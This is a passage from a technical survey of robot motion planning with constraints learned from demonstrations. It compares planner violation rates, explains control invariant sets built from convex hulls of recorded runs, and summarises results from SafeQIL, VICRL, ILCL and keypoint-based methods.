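Each planner switched to a new path after violating a constraint, so it could violate several in one flight. The table gives averages and standard deviations for both tests. The two optimistic planners were different programs, but both treated ambiguous ground as free.

| Planner | Maze: cost | Payload: violations per flight |
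|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed-safe | 6.29 | no plan exists |
| Weighs risk | 1.28 ± 0.27 | 0.54 ± 0.94 |
| Scenario approach | not tested | 1.30 ± 1.36 |
| Optimistic | 5.51 ± 1.65 | 9.10 ± 4.65 |

The optimistic planner followed almost the same rule as the "not definitely unsafe" fallback, and it broke a constraint about nine times per flight. This fallback is therefore suitable only where a violation does little harm.

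The best planner averaged only 0.54 violations per flight. Its first plan satisfied 69.1% of the possible constraints, so it had about a 31% chance of at least one violation. Its backup plans after one, two, three and four violations satisfied 54.9%, 56.3%, 73.9% and 98.0% of the constraints that still fit. These figures imply an average of about 0.53 violations per flight, very close to the measured value. The planner's risk estimate was accurate, although the true constraints again came from the probabilities it assumed.

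Here the lower-cost planner did sacrifice safety. It learned the control limit by exceeding it and the obstacles by colliding with them. Such violations may be acceptable if they only mean lightly touching a padded wall, but not if they could drop a load that must never fall.

Chou and colleagues also tested an arm that had to move from below a shelf to above it. The learner assumed a single box-shaped obstacle, but the arm hit a second box. No single box could explain both this collision and the earlier data, so a planner restricted to the guaranteed-safe region could have hit the second box too. After the learner allowed for two boxes and planned again, the arm reached its goal with 8.19 radians of joint movement, compared with 18.24 for a version that used neither the demonstrations nor the box assumption, and 143.31 for an optimistic planner.

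### Staying safe between time steps and afterwards

A plan can consist entirely of safe points and still lead to a crash, for example if the robot hits something between two of them. At 10 meters per second with half-second steps, the points are 5 meters apart, so a wall can fit between them.

Extracted boxes help with this. If two consecutive points are in the same certified box and the robot moves in a straight line between them, the whole line is safe. The size of a box also limits how quickly the robot can leave it. A robot at the center of a box with a half-width of 1.5 meters, moving at no more than 3 meters per second, needs at least half a second to reach the edge.

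The other reason is that a planner may be unable to stay safe after reaching a safe point. A car moving at 20 meters per second toward a wall 10 meters away hasn't hit anything yet. But if it can slow down by at most 8 meters per second every second, it needs 25 meters to stop, so it can no longer avoid the wall.

The planner therefore needs a set of states that the agent can always stay inside, called a control invariant set. From every state in it, some allowed control keeps the agent in the set.

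In *Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks* (2017), Rosolia and Borrelli build such sets from recordings of a system that repeats a task. They store every state from the runs that reached the goal. From any stored state, the system can stay safe by repeating the recorded controls until it reaches the goal, where it can rest. If the system is linear and its constraints are convex, it can also stay safe from any state in the convex hull of the stored states.

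For example, suppose a cart moves along a track toward a goal at position 0, with a wall just behind it. Each second, its position changes by its current speed, and the controller can then change the speed by at most 1. Two successful runs, written as (position, speed), are

- (−3, 2), then (−1, 1), then (0, 0);
- (−1, 0), then (−1, 1), then (0, 0).

The state (−2, 1) is halfway between the two starting states, and neither run visited it. The first run began by reducing the speed by 1 and the second by increasing it by 1, so the halfway control leaves the speed unchanged. This takes the cart to (−1, 1), which is in both recordings, and the cart can follow them from there to the goal.

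A learner that is given the shape of the safe set, a box of positions and speeds, would certify the state (−1, 2), because the position and the speed each appear in the recordings. The certificate is correct, since the cart hasn't hit the wall yet. But one second later the cart will be at position 1, beyond the wall, whatever the controller does. The hull of the recordings doesn't contain (−1, 2), so a planner that stays in the hull avoids this state.

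The general proof is short. Suppose the system moves from x to Ax + Bu under control u, and x is a weighted average of stored states zᵢ with weights αᵢ. If the controller uses the same weighted average of the recorded controls uᵢ, the next state is

Ax + Bu = Σ αᵢ(Azᵢ + Buᵢ).

Each term in brackets is the next state in a recording, so the weighted average of these terms is in the hull. Adding successful runs can only enlarge the hull, which gives the planner more room.

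Rosolia and Borrelli's controller is given the constraints. It plans a few steps ahead and requires only the last planned state to be in the hull, so it can leave the hull on the way and find better routes. A learner that isn't given the constraints can't do this unless it can certify that the states in between are safe. But if the unknown safe set is convex and the system is linear, every state in the hull is safe and has a safe future, so a planner can guarantee both by staying in the hull.

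Disturbances such as wind weaken this result. *Robust Learning Model Predictive Control for Linear Systems Performing Iterative Tasks* (2019) points out that the hull of the stored states alone is no longer invariant, because a gust can push the system out of it. The paper instead uses the hull of all states the disturbances could have led to. *Sample-Based Learning Model Predictive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems* (2019) proves a similar result for hulls of sets that each stay invariant under disturbances.

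Nonlinear systems are harder because averaging two controls may not average their effects. If nothing disturbs the system, the agent can still stay safe from any recorded state by repeating what it did before. *Minimum Time Learning Model Predictive Control* (2019) extends the result about hulls to one class of nonlinear systems, using a separate hull for each time step.

CoCoRL instead avoids dead ends by using a hull of whole policies, whose totals already include what happens later. But these totals are discounted averages, so a disaster late in a run may count for very little.

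### What recent work says about the cost of caution

Results from 2025 and 2026 mostly concern learners that return one policy or one constraint. They show how much reward these learners lose when they try to be safe, but not how much a planner would lose by satisfying every constraint that fits the demonstrations. Chou and colleagues' maze still tests this more directly.

Papadopoulos and Vouros give the most detailed figures. Their method, SafeQIL, lowers the estimated value of states that look unlike the demonstrations, which discourages the agent from entering them. They compared it with two other methods on four simulated tasks, with 40 human demonstrations for each. One was an ordinary reinforcement learner that ignored the constraints. The other was VICRL, an earlier method that infers a probability distribution over constraints. Each entry below gives the average reward, then the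 average hazard score (lower is better).

| Task | Ignores constraints | SafeQIL | VICRL | Human demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal among obstacles | 27.5 / 49.2 | 5.3 / 34.2 | 21.9 / 63.0 | 11.4 / 0 |
| Circle within boundaries | 58.8 / 392.2 | 27.1 / 29.3 | 26.3 / 5.5 | 24.3 / 0 |
| Press buttons with a car | 19.5 / 299.3 | −3.8 / 70.1 | −14.1 / 34.7 | 14.1 / 0 |
| Push an object with a car | 1.5 / 245.4 | −0.6 / 57.2 | −9.1 / 55.8 | 7.5 / 0 |

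On the first task, SafeQIL earned about 81% less reward than the unconstrained agent, and its hazard score was only 30% lower. On the second, it earned 54% less reward and its hazard score was 93% lower. VICRL did even better on the second task, with about the same reward as SafeQIL and far fewer violations. On both car tasks, however, VICRL was so restricted that it failed. The averages come from only three training runs per method, and some results vary widely. For example, SafeQIL's hazard score on the button task has a standard deviation of 73.

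In the last column, the human demonstrators never violated a constraint and earned a positive reward on all four tasks. On the pushing task they even earned more than the agent that ignored the constraints. On the car tasks, safe behavior could have earned far more than either safe learner did. Much of the learners' shortfall in reward therefore came from learning too little from the demonstrations rather than from staying safe.

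Other researchers report smaller losses. In *ILCL*, Cho, Jang and Park (2025) learn rules about the order of events, such as keeping a peg in contact with a hole while inserting it. A region of safe points can represent such a rule only if each point also includes what has happened so far. On four simulated tasks, their method had the lowest violation scores of the methods they compared and earned rewards close to the expert's. But it returns a single rule, so it doesn't keep the robot from breaking other rules that would also fit the demonstrations.

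In *Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) learn limits on distances and orientations from video by tracking a few points on each object. Their planner adds a safety margin based on how much its prediction errors may have accumulated, and they report that it planned more safely than the methods they compared it with. Such margins make the usable region smaller. For example, if the error could grow by 1 centimeter per step, a robot planning 20 steps ahead would have to stay 20 centimeters from every learned boundary by the end, so it couldn't use a gap 30 centimeters wide. Planning fewer steps at a time would make the gap usable, but the robot would then need another way to avoid dead ends.
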